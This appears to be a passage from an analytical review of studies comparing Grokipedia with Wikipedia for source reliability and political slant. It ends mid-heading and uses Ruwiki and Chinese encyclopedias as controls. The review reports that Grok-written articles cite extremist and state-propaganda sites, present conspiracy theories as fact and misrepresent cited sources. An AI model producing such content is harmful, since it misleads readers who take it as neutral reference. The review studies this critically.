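
The expert raters could share the Wikipedia editors' politics, so their ratings do not fully answer the objection. The specific sites Grokipedia cited are stronger evidence. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and Infowars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither. Few conservatives would say that fairness requires citing Stormfront. In its article on the "Clinton body count" conspiracy theory, Grokipedia used Infowars as a source for suspicions about a former aide's suicide, without warning readers about the site's record.

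But many of the doubtful sources have little to do with the American right. Among the sites that Wikipedia's articles cited at most once, Grokipedia cited the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* 2,903 times and Iran's Press TV 778 times, compared with 566 times for Breitbart. It cited Ancient Origins, which critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, 7,665 times. This looks more like the output of a model with few restrictions on its sources than of one instructed to prefer conservative ones. If xAI relaxed the restrictions on purpose, that was an editorial decision, but these figures do not show a political motive for it.

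Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations that users had with the chatbot and then shared, in addition to citations of posts on X, some of them by Musk. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt relied on a conversation in which the user had asked for "some dirt" on him, and one of Grok's claims ended up in the article's first section. A request like that produces a one-sided answer whatever the user's politics, and the encyclopedia then presents it as neutral fact. By September 2026, Grokipedia had also begun to cite its own articles. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 such citations in 29 of their 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel, but had found none in the 69 articles from November 2025.

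### The political leaning of the news sources

Reliability and political leaning are different things, since a newspaper can be accurate and still lean to one side. Mohammadi and Yasseri measured leaning directly, by giving each news outlet a score *b* from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaging the scores of the outlets that an article cites:

L = Σ nᵢbᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of times the article cites outlet *i*, so every repeat citation counts. The shift for a pair of articles is Grokipedia's L minus Wikipedia's, and a positive shift is a move to the right. The table gives an invented example.

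| Outlet | Score | Wikipedia's citations | Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal newspaper | −0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| News agency | −0.1 | 8 | 5 |
| Conservative broadcaster | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Wikipedia's article scores (−4.0 − 0.8 + 1.0) / 20 = −0.19, and Grokipedia's scores (−2.4 − 0.5 + 2.0) / 15 = −0.06. Grokipedia's article is 0.13 further right, although both articles still rely mostly on outlets left of zero.

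The real results were similar in kind. Among the pairs with clearly different text, the average shift was to the right, but many individual articles shifted to the left. Pairs with similar text hardly shifted at all. Mohammadi and Yasseri plot the average shift on a chart but do not give the number in the text. The shift was too small to move Grokipedia's rewritten articles to the right of center, and the news outlets they cited most were still mostly left-leaning. Trinity College Dublin's press release on the study, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), explains that the two encyclopedias have a similar leaning overall, though its headline could suggest a larger difference.

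The shift to the right was largest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. The results section of the preprint also names languages and business, so the list seems to depend on details of the analysis. Politics was among the subjects that Grok rewrote most, but not among those that shifted most. That is surprising if xAI told Grok to prefer conservative outlets, because political articles should then have changed a lot in that direction.

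In the preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi suggest that a shift concentrated in contested subjects might reflect "a systematic decision by the creators", but admit that nobody can check this without the prompts. The published article rightly omits the suggestion. Grok rewrote contested subjects more than others, so any preference in its choice of sources would show up mostly in those subjects, whether or not anyone intended that preference.

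Grok could also have shifted the score to the right without adding any conservative sources. If it had kept Wikipedia's citations in the invented example but removed half of those to the liberal newspaper, the score would have risen from −0.19 to −0.12. Something like this may have happened, since news makes up a smaller share of Grokipedia's sources than of Wikipedia's. The score also counts only news sources, so it ignores more than two thirds of Grokipedia's citations in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample, including all those to think tanks and posts on X.

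The outlets' scores depend on who shares their stories on social media, so a careful newspaper with liberal readers counts as left-leaning. Zero on the scale is therefore not a neutral standard, and the scores cannot show whether a small shift toward it is a correction or a new bias.

A more basic objection is that an outlet's score ignores what the cited article says. A conservative column in the *New York Times* and a *Times* investigation of a Democratic senator both count as left-leaning sources. In Mehdizadeh and colleagues' data, opinion pieces made up less than 3% of citations in each encyclopedia, so columns that disagree with their newspaper's readers are probably too rare to distort the averages much.

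News reports are a bigger problem. Mohammadi and Yasseri acknowledge that they measured the outlets and not the content. Grok could fill a senator's biography with scandals taken only from the *Times*, and the article would score as left-leaning. It could also cite a balanced report for only its most damaging sentence, or for something the report does not say. To detect misuse of a source, someone has to read it beside the sentence that cites it. When Tuquero did this on a small scale for PolitiFact, she found that many articles came almost entirely from Wikipedia and that sourcing problems appeared where the articles differed from Wikipedia's.

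The articles on media bias in the United States show how misleading a score could be. The Wikipedia passage that Triedman and Mantzarlis quote traces the history of American journalism from partisan newspapers to the internet. Grokipedia's article defines media bias as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the mainstream press. To support that definition, the article would need to cite many of the newspapers it criticizes, and each citation would move its score to the left.

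## Political framing as judged by readers and by language models

A person or a program has to read a passage to judge whether it flatters or disparages its subject, because citation counts and similarity scores cannot show this. Reporters made these judgments first, on pages they chose themselves. Researchers then used language models, which can process thousands of articles but may have political leanings.

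### What reporters found on contested pages

In Grokipedia's first three weeks, Wired, The Atlantic and the Guardian published close readings of it. Wired found a false claim that pornography had worsened the AIDS epidemic. The Atlantic found that Grokipedia treated the "white genocide" conspiracy theory as fact. The Guardian found admiring entries on several white nationalists and Holocaust deniers. One presented the Holocaust denier David Irving as a symbol of "resistance to institutional suppression of unorthodox historical inquiry".

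Some of the slant that reporters described came from the order of the material. The Forward, a Jewish American news outlet, noted that the article on pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, argues at length for it. The criticism section comes nearly 4,000 words later and argues against the criticisms as it lists them. The article on apartheid describes South Africa's economic growth before it mentions the "stark disparities" between Black and white citizens.

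Grokipedia articles also tend to answer criticism of their subjects by questioning the critics. The Irving article blames the mainstream dismissal of his work on biased sources. The Intercept's *Elon Musk’s Anti-Woke Wikipedia Is Calling Hitler “The Führer”* (2025) describes a section on media bias in the article about Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and a long section on the "biases" of the United Nations and human rights groups in the coverage of Gaza. A researcher could test how common this is by counting how often each encyclopedia calls a person's critics biased in a random sample of biographies, with separate counts for people on the left and on the right.

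Some of the reporters' findings don't depend on one's view of Wikipedia. The Forward checked the source cited in the Zionism article for the statement that Arab leaders caused most of the violence in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that the source criticizes that idea. But bad citations are not always political. PolitiFact found that Grok had added her father's 2021 death to the article on the singer Feist, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs.

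Reporters can misread a text too. The Intercept says Grokipedia accused Germany's domestic intelligence agency of "downplaying" the AfD's achievements. But the sentence The Intercept quotes, though favorable to the AfD, criticizes the German media's "framing" and mentions the agency only because the media report on its investigations.

The text also changed while reporters were examining it. In November 2025, Grok replaced an opening that called Hitler the "Austrian-born Führer of Germany" with one that called him a politician and dictator. The Intercept reports, however, that the newer version did not get to the Holocaust until thousands of words into the article, unlike an earlier version.

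Adair, who founded a fact-checking site that many conservatives distrust, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article on his career in journalism and none in Wikipedia's 700-word version. But Wikipedia's article contained no criticism of his work, while Grokipedia's had a section on it. Adair saw some value in that section, and he thinks AI can bring balance to articles that need it. A measure of tone would record the same section as hostility toward him.

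None of these readings gives a rate, because the reporters chose the pages. Even a small random sample would be more informative. If a reporter drew 20 controversial articles at random and found that 12 disparaged one side's critics, the true share would probably lie between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but a reporter couldn't calculate one from hand-picked examples, even with 200 of them.

### Six articles and a classifier trained on newspapers

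Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, instead of human readers. In November and December 2025, they downloaded the encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration to compare them.

The classifier was trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles. It scores a text from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and correctly identifies about 81% of left-leaning newspaper articles and 89% of right-leaning ones. Eibl and colleagues scored every sentence and averaged the scores for each article.

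Grokipedia's average was further to the right than Wikipedia's on all six subjects. If neither encyclopedia leaned further right, that would happen by chance one time in 64. The difference was statistically significant for all but abortion and cannabis. Most of the averages in both encyclopedias were on the left half of the scale. Eibl and colleagues concluded that Grokipedia had a "modest but consistent" lean to the right of Wikipedia and was not the extreme right-wing encyclopedia that many people imagine.

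The classifier's errors would more likely shrink a real difference than create one. If 30% of Wikipedia's sentences and 40% of Grokipedia's leaned right, a classifier with these error rates would label 40% and 47% as right-leaning. This assumes that it makes the same errors on both encyclopedias. It also assumes that it is as accurate on single encyclopedia sentences as on newspaper articles, which is doubtful.

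Another problem is that the classifier seems to respond to which facts an article includes at least as much as to how the article frames them. In Eibl and colleagues' examples, a Grokipedia sentence labeled left-leaning reports that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. One labeled right-leaning reports that the Czech Republic amended its charter of rights to protect armed self-defense. Both sentences state facts. Choosing facts can be a form of slant, but an article could also score further right just because it covers more countries' gun laws.

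They also looked at the first 18% of each article, because people read about that share of the words on a web page. For each subject, they scored from 0 to 1 how strongly each encyclopedia tended to put left-leaning or right-leaning sentences near the top. The encyclopedias' scores differed by only 0.07 on average for left-leaning sentences, but by 0.28 for right-leaning ones, which Grokipedia generally placed nearer the top. One subject had a difference of 0.73, and without it the 0.28 average falls to 0.19. Six pairs of articles are too few to support conclusions about the rest of Grokipedia.

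### Four language models rate 1,394 politicians' biographies

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, by Filippos Vlahos, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, covers far more articles. They started with 9,752 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They kept those who had articles of at least 300 words in both encyclopedias and whose party's positions had been rated by experts. Further checks left 1,394 politicians from 145 countries, including 75 from the United States.

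The study used articles collected on 26 March 2026, twelve days after Grokipedia's mass rewrite. By then, Grokipedia's articles on these politicians averaged about 6,500 words, down from about 15,500 in version 0.1, so the results may not apply to the launch text.

The party ratings come from V-Party, a dataset in which political scientists score parties on their policies and conduct. Vlahos and colleagues used nine of its scales, including economic left and right, openness to immigration, support for LGBT equality, and commitment to free elections and democratic norms. Using experts was a good choice, because if language models had placed the politicians from left to right, the models' biases would have affected both the ratings and the scale. However, each politician gets their party's scores, so a moderate minister and a radical one from the same party look identical.

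Four LLM judges then rated every article: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and the French model Mistral Medium 3.5. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy does, and it did not name the encyclopedia. Each judge chose one of five labels, from "strongly biased against" the politician (−2) through neutral (0) to "strongly biased in favor" (2).

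The judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. Most of the bias they found favored the politician, especially on Grokipedia. The table shows how often each judge called an article neutral.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |
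| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 5.5 |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia's articles neutral less often than Wikipedia's. The average difference is 9.2 points, but 5.8 without Claude.

An encyclopedia could flatter politicians of every party without being slanted, so Vlahos and colleagues also examined which politicians benefited. For each politician *i* and judge *m*, they subtracted Grokipedia's rating from Wikipedia's:

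ΔYᵢₘ = Yᵢₘ(Wikipedia) − Yᵢₘ(Grokipedia)

A negative result means that Grokipedia's article was more favorable. They then fitted this equation:

ΔYᵢₘ = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉ + ε

Each *x* is one of the party's nine scores, measured in standard deviations from the sample average. About two thirds of the values in a typical distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average. α is the expected difference for a politician whose party is average on every scale. Each β is the change in that difference when the party's score on one scale rises by one standard deviation and its other eight scores stay the same.

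The estimate of α was −0.165, so Grokipedia was slightly more favorable to the average politician. Right-wing economics had the largest coefficient in magnitude, −0.226. Support for LGBT equality had a coefficient of 0.172, so Wikipedia was relatively more favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties. The other two clear effects were smaller: 0.055 for women's equality at work and −0.081 for commitment to democratic norms.

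For example, if a politician's party is one standard deviation to the right on economics, one below average on LGBT equality, and average otherwise, the expected difference is −0.165 − 0.226 − 0.172 = −0.563, or more than half a step on the five-point scale in Grokipedia's favor. If the party holds the opposite views, the expected difference is −0.165 + 0.226 + 0.172 = 0.233, in Wikipedia's favor. Individual articles vary a lot around these averages, and the nine scales together explain 12.4% of the variation in the differences.

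The published margins of error are probably too small, because they are calculated as if each politician were an independent observation, even though members of the same party share the same scores. The coefficients for economics and LGBT equality are about 11 and 6 times their standard errors, so they would probably remain statistically significant after a correction. The two smaller coefficients are about 2.3 times their standard errors and might not.

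Grokipedia's articles may be generally favorable to politicians because they draw on what politicians publish about themselves. A contributor to Prospect, a British magazine, notes that the site accepts people's published statements about themselves as sources. That would explain the economic coefficient only if right-wing politicians published more about themselves, or if Grok relied more heavily on what they published.

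Vlahos and colleagues also fitted a separate equation for each encyclopedia. Right-wing economics had a coefficient of 0.221 on Grokipedia and almost zero on Wikipedia, so the economic tilt comes from Grokipedia's articles. This fits the extra praise that Hadad and colleagues found in Grokipedia's introductions to figures on the American right. On LGBT equality, Wikipedia tilted toward politicians from supportive parties (0.077) and Grokipedia tilted away from them (−0.095).

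These equations explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 5.9% of the variation in Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues attribute both figures to ideology, but the equations also include a term for each judge, and some judges rate articles more favorably than others. Based on the published averages, differences between judges account for about 7 percentage points of Grokipedia's figure and 4 of Wikipedia's. Ideology would then explain about 15% of the variation on Grokipedia and less than 2% on Wikipedia, a proportionally greater contrast. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) likewise found that American politicians' ideology affects their biographies more strongly on Grokipedia.

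### How far to trust the judges

All four judges gave the same label to 24% of the articles, and their labels were within one step of each other on 88%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.40. Much of the disagreement came from how strict each judge was about calling an article neutral. DeepSeek called 87% of all articles neutral, while Claude called 25% neutral.

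Subtracting one rating from the other removes part of this problem. If a judge adds half a point to every article, the half point cancels out. A judge's dislike of right-wing politicians also cancels out if it lowers the ratings of both articles about a politician equally. But Claude's ratings vary more than the other judges', so Claude has the most influence on the combined coefficients. Fitting the equation separately for each judge would show whether the economic tilt depends on Claude.

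Subtraction does not remove a judge's bias if that bias varies with the text. Suppose Grokipedia flattered everyone equally, but the judges detected the flattery only in biographies of right-wing politicians. They would rate those biographies as biased and those of liberals as neutral, and the subtraction would show a tilt that did not exist. All four judges could make this mistake, because most language models lean left of center. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* acknowledges this, and *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of bias detection in news, cites similar findings.

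Vlahos and colleagues tried to guard against a shared bias by choosing judges from different countries and companies. Grok was the obvious candidate for a conservative judge, although tests of its politics have given conflicting results. Some place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. In this study, Grok agreed with each of the other judges more closely than any two of them agreed with each other, so it did not act as a conservative dissenter.

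The ratings of Wikipedia's articles are some evidence against a shared bias. If the judges were especially quick to see flattery of right-wing politicians, they should have found some in Wikipedia too, but the coefficient for economics was only −0.005. However, Wikipedia's prose is drier and may have contained little flattery for them to notice. A more direct test would be to change only the politician's name, party and positions in a Grokipedia biography to those of an opponent and see whether the rating changes.

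Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's ratings of Grokipedia show that the pattern lies in the articles and not in the raters. The ratings are some evidence for this, since a judge could easily favor writing from its own family of models, which would have helped Grokipedia. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that an LLM judge scored work produced with OpenAI's GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, but work produced with Claude only 0.16 points higher. However, if Grok shares the other models' politics, its agreement with them adds little evidence. Grok also found only a small difference, rating 914 of Grokipedia's articles neutral and 976 of Wikipedia's.

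### Whose idea of neutrality the judges use

The prompt's definition of neutrality, which resembles Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, could also have helped Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* notes that Wikipedia's idea of neutrality is unusual among encyclopedias. An encyclopedia that treats Wikipedia's preferred sources as unreliable will rate poorly under that idea of neutrality even if it applies its own standard fairly.

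When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the 800 new ratings matched the old ones. But the prompt still described a neutral article as one with "balanced treatment of controversies", so the judges were not relying entirely on their own idea of neutrality. It would also have been more useful to measure whether the difference between the encyclopedias changed, rather than how often labels changed, because a few labels moving in the same direction could affect that difference.

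An earlier experiment suggests that removing a definition has little effect. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models could detect bias in 300 passages from Wikipedia edits. Half were passages that an editor had changed for breaking Wikipedia's neutrality policy (NPOV), and half were editors' neutral rewrites. Accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts that contained Wikipedia's definition of neutrality and prompts that contained almost no definition. The models seemed to apply existing standards of neutrality that the prompt hardly changed.

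The best result in that experiment was 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 called far too many passages biased, and a Mistral model called too few. These models are much weaker than the ones Vlahos and colleagues used, and a short passage gives a judge less evidence than a whole biography. But newer models still differ in how readily they call a passage biased.

Vlahos and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not check their judges against human raters. Results from similar tasks are encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding in 14 political science papers with 13 models, three trained coders and 165 online workers. Recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), the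 majority vote of a panel of LLM judges matched that of five human raters on 86% of a sample of 30 texts about history.

Agreement also depends on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of human raters. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five online workers. The workers' scores were reliable, so they were apparently looking for something different. Wikipedia's editors might therefore confirm the ratings of Grokipedia even if a sample of ordinary readers did not.

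### Why readers disagree about the same article

Ashkinaze and colleagues showed online workers two rewrites of a biased passage, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The workers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. GPT-4 had also made many grammar and style changes unrelated to neutrality, which may have influenced the workers' choices. Readers comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia might also mistake smooth prose for fairness, although Adair's opinion of Grok's writing suggests that this would not always favor Grokipedia.

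Hiding the source from readers matters because expectations affect judgment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' ratings of AI systems reflected their expectations more than the systems' performance. Someone who knows a paragraph comes from Elon Musk's encyclopedia may judge it differently from someone who thinks it comes from Wikipedia.

Partisans would still disagree about bias if nobody told them the source. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favored the other side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

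One reason is that people notice and remember the passages that hurt their side. Another is that they compare a text with what they believe to be true. If a reader is sure that her side is right, an article that gives both sides equal space seems to give the other side more than it deserves. For example, a writer for UnHerd, a British opinion site, faults Wikipedia's article on the Covid-19 lab-leak theory for warning readers that it is a conspiracy theory, and notes approvingly that Grokipedia's does not. Someone who considers the theory baseless would think Grokipedia's article is slanted because it lacks the warning.

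Researchers can reduce this problem by having each person rate both encyclopedias' articles on the same subject, with names, notices and formatting removed. Readers may find both versions too liberal or too conservative depending on their own politics, but subtracting one rating from the other cancels out that general impression. If readers from both parties still placed Grokipedia's version to the right of Wikipedia's, even if they disagreed about which was fair, their own politics would be a poor explanation for the difference.

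## Encyclopedias aligned with governments as a check on the methods

People dispute whether anyone steers Grokipedia, so researchers can't use it to check that their methods work. They need a positive control, a case where they know steering exists. If a method detects no steering there, its failure to detect any elsewhere means little. Encyclopedias that follow a government's line are obvious candidates, because some of their operators openly say they do.

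Ruwiki, a copy of Russian-language Wikipedia that opened in June 2023, is the best documented of these encyclopedias. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had directed Wikimedia RU, a non-profit that supported the Russian edition. He told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) that "Russia has its own laws", and that adapting an article begins with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt", before any consultation with lawyers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ruwiki (Wikipedia fork)*, he says that the site is independent of the government, and he has not named its investors. Ruwiki is therefore a good test of whether a method can detect a slant, but less useful for testing whether it can trace that slant to an owner.

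*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that differences between Wikipedia and sites like Ruwiki are "potentially trivial" findings, since these sites set out to be different. That makes the sites useful as controls, because researchers know in advance what a detection method should find. But a method that labeled every encyclopedia as steered would also pass this test, so researchers need some unsteered cases too.

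### How researchers found Ruwiki's changes

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,925,452 pages on Ruwiki with Russian Wikipedia, using data from May to September 2023. Ruwiki runs on the same software as Wikipedia, and it copied each article's history along with the text. Every saved version in that history has its own number, so the researchers looked for the number of Ruwiki's latest version in Russian Wikipedia's history. The page was an unchanged copy if the number appeared there. Otherwise, someone at Ruwiki had edited the page, and the researchers went back to the last version that the two sites shared.

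They then compared Ruwiki's text with that shared version, so later edits on Wikipedia could not affect the result. To tell a reworded sentence from a deletion and an unrelated addition, they used the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into another. They counted pairs with a similarity above 0.6 as one changed sentence.

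Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%. On a little under half of those, they had changed only things like tags, references or formatting. Another 17,745 pages were unavailable, and the rest were exact copies. The changed pages accounted for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and Wikipedia's editors reverted edits to them almost twice as often as edits to the copied pages.

The study left out articles that Ruwiki had written from scratch, and it could not explain why some pages were unavailable. The unavailable pages far outnumbered the roughly 110 missing articles on the war in Ukraine that the news outlet Bumaga counted, and a surprisingly large share were about the United States.

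### What Ruwiki's editors changed

To group the changes, Trokhymovych and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarize each page's edits in at most 40 words. They turned the summaries into vectors and used a program to group similar ones. Eight groups gave the clearest separation. The model then read 20 examples from each group before naming it, and checked whether each summary fitted its group's name and description.

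Only 78.1% of members fitted their assigned group. The group the model named "LGBT Rights and History" was a collection of unrelated edits, and just 1.6% of its members fitted. After the model reassigned the misfits, some to a new "other" category, the overall share that fitted rose to 92%. The table shows each group's final share of the 30,599 classified pages.

| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
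| Moving occupied Ukrainian territory to Russia | 24.2% |
| General metadata | 18.2% |
| Cultural metadata, such as age labels | 11.8% |
| Terms for the war in Ukraine | 11.2% |
| Removing a category that advised caution when editing | 10.4% |
| Sanctions | 8.2% |
| Tags for medicines under Russian law | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Because the same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and checked the fit, the 92% mostly measures the model's consistency with its own judgments. But simpler counts support the main finding. Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia. Its editors often replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian name of a region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", the name used by the Russian-backed authorities. The sources they added most often belonged to the Russian government or the occupation administrations,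 and many of those they removed belonged to the Ukrainian government.

Counts like these can mislead. Ruwiki's editors deleted the name "Russia" from more pages than any other name, apparently because they preferred "Russian Federation". A researcher who looked only at deletions might think they were removing references to the country.

About 44% of the changes relate to the war. Much of the rest is routine maintenance, such as an edit that only corrected the broadcast times of a television show. Many of the changes therefore have no obvious political purpose, even in an openly steered encyclopedia.

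Counting pages also doesn't show how much each page changed. The graphic designer Konstantin Konovalov counted characters instead, and found 205,000 changed in articles on freedom of speech and 158,000 in articles on human rights. These subjects barely show up in the table, where a rewritten article on censorship counts the same as an article that now places a lake in Russia instead of Ukraine.

### How the Grokipedia methods might do on Ruwiki

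No one seems to have run the main Grokipedia measures on Ruwiki, but the study's examples suggest where they would fail. In the article on the lake Zburevsky Kut, an edit replaced "Kherson region, Ukraine" with "Kherson region of Russia". Changes of this kind were the largest group, but comparing the meaning of 250-token chunks would barely detect them.

An LLM judge that read only Ruwiki's version could miss other changes. For example, Wikipedia said that Vladimir Samokish was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Ruwiki says only that he is on the sanctions lists. Ruwiki's sentence is accurate and sounds neutral, so the judge would need Wikipedia's version to notice the omission.

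Averages and random samples would do badly too, because Ruwiki's editors changed the text of only 0.96% of pages. If each of those pages moved a full point on a scale of slant, the site's average would move by about 0.01. A random sample of 100 pages would have a 38% chance of containing none of the changed pages. But those pages had about 9.6% of the page views, so a sample of 100 drawn in proportion to readership would contain about ten. Sampling by readership, with a separate sample of disputed subjects, would probably be a better way to find a few steered articles.

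Failures to censor can mislead researchers as well. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found that Ruwiki's article on the late opposition politician Alexey Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation listed all 29 of the foundation's investigative films, with view counts, while Russian Wikipedia's article mentioned six. Ruwiki's search assistant also explained how to get around Russia's website blocks. Meduza thinks the editors could not keep up with two million entries. A few articles that embarrass an owner are therefore weak evidence that he is not steering the rest.

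### Why Grokipedia's edits are harder to follow

Ruwiki's edit history shows which account made each change. Novaya Gazeta Europe traced much of the censorship to an account called Beginner6767, which began editing in late June 2023 and went on to cut several articles a day. The account also removed links to independent media, including Novaya Gazeta Europe.

In August 2023, 53% of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, or 11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that this may be because Ruwiki pays its editors, but note that Wikipedia's volunteers may live in more time zones. A Ruwiki employee told the publication Point that it pays some of its authors, which makes the first explanation more likely.

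DiResta writes that Grokipedia launched with "no human editors, no Talk pages", and for the articles Grok wrote from scratch, researchers have only the finished text. Triedman and Mantzarlis could not know exactly which version of a Wikipedia article Grok had read, so a difference between the two texts might come from a later Wikipedia edit. They also could not tell whether Grok had removed a fact or never picked it up. The log for articles adapted from Wikipedia attributes the changes to Grok but does not show who wrote Grok's instructions.

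Repeating the Ruwiki study would be harder now. In April 2024 readers found they could no longer compare two versions of an article, according to *Ruwiki (Wikipedia fork)*. Since 2025 the site has used AI to write and update articles, and since January 2026 only verified editors can change them.

Even a full edit history doesn't always show who is behind a change. Ruwiki administrators removed the word "propaganda" and a mention of Andrei Kostin, head of the bank VTB, from the article on the journalist Naila Asker-Zade. Some observers took this as a hint that VTB was connected to Ruwiki, but a later investigation pointed to a different bank, Rossiya.

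### Chinese encyclopedias

Qiuwen Baike is the closest Chinese equivalent of Ruwiki. Former members of a group of mainland Chinese Wikipedia editors opened it in June 2023 as a copy of Chinese Wikipedia, and its stated policy is an objective point of view "based on Chinese values". It has removed material on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the internment camps in Xinjiang and the Falun Gong religious movement. It is difficult to sample because its random-article button draws from a list of "good articles", and only users who have verified a mainland Chinese phone number can get a truly random page.

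BaiduWiki is closer to Grokipedia because it relies on AI. Baidu, China's largest search company, launched it in January 2026 in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. The South China Morning Post, which puts the launch slightly later, reports that several AI agents had translated BaiduWiki's million entries from Baidu Baike, the company's Chinese encyclopedia. Baidu Baike has more than 30 million entries, most of which were not translated, so a missing English article on a censored subject is by itself weak evidence of steering. If an article is slanted, a researcher would need to read the Chinese original to see whether the slant came from it or from the translation.

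No one appears to have measured how either site compares with Wikipedia on censored subjects. The closest study is *Who's the Boss?* (2013), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab looked up 5,143 keywords in Baidu Baike, taken from Chinese Wikipedia and from lists of censored terms, and found matching articles for 3,600. Baidu Baike's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had about 2,000 characters, while Wikipedia's had over 20,000, even though the Baidu articles in the sample were longer on average.

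Many of the gaps had causes other than censorship. Baidu Baike listed the film *500 Days of Summer* under a different Chinese title, so it appeared to be missing. Chinese Wikipedia had many editors in Taiwan, which made it an imperfect benchmark for mainland readers' interests.

A suspicious gap could come from the government, the company or cautious volunteers. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, note that Baidu Baike had no page for the "June 4th Incident", as the Tiananmen massacre is often called in Chinese, or for the activist Chen Guangcheng. They add that without an internal list, nobody can know how many gaps result from government censorship. The clearest clue in the Citizen Lab study was an error message on some locked pages of a rival encyclopedia, Hudong, which said that users could not edit "sensitive entries". The message shows that Hudong had marked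 certain subjects for special treatment, which a comparison of the articles could only have suggested.

### Russia's war and Putin on three encyclopedias

Meduza's *Grokipedia vs. Ruwiki* (2025) compared both sites with Wikipedia three days after Grokipedia's launch. Meduza is an independent Russian news outlet that Russia has outlawed. It chose a handful of politically charged pages, so its findings give examples of differences but don't show how often they occur.

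Ruwiki's article on the war in Ukraine is titled "Hostilities in Ukraine" and opens by calling it "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the United States and NATO". Grokipedia's article acknowledges that Russia "initiated a full-scale invasion". But its second sentence gives Russia's stated aims, including "denazifying" Ukraine and protecting Russian speakers from alleged persecution, without mentioning that there was no systematic persecution and that Nazis do not govern Ukraine. Meduza calls this false balance. Encyclopedias normally attribute such aims to the government that stated them, so the fault is the missing rebuttal. The omission could come from a general instruction to present every side rather than from sympathy for Russia.

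Ruwiki's article on Putin reads mostly like state media, and even its criticism section consists largely of compliments from foreign leaders. Grokipedia's article is less admiring, though it often repeats the Kremlin's statements uncritically. Yet only Ruwiki's mentions the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest. Judging the articles only by whether they mention the warrant would make Grokipedia seem more protective of Putin than a site designed to comply with Russian law, which is plainly wrong for the articles as a whole.

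Comparing how each site treats different leaders is more informative. Ruwiki protected Putin but was harsher on Donald Trump than Russian Wikipedia was, mentioning his criminal conviction in the second sentence of its article on him. Grokipedia left out Trump's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and a court ruling that Trump had defamed the writer E. Jean Carroll.

The amount of changed text is a poor measure of steering, as the articles on transgender people show. Ruwiki copied most of Russian Wikipedia's article, but its editors removed the central claim that transgender identity "is not a disease or a disorder". Grokipedia's article differed far more from Wikipedia's and repeatedly suggested that transgender identity is a "social contagion". A similarity score would flag only Grokipedia's article.

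### Which signs of steering recur

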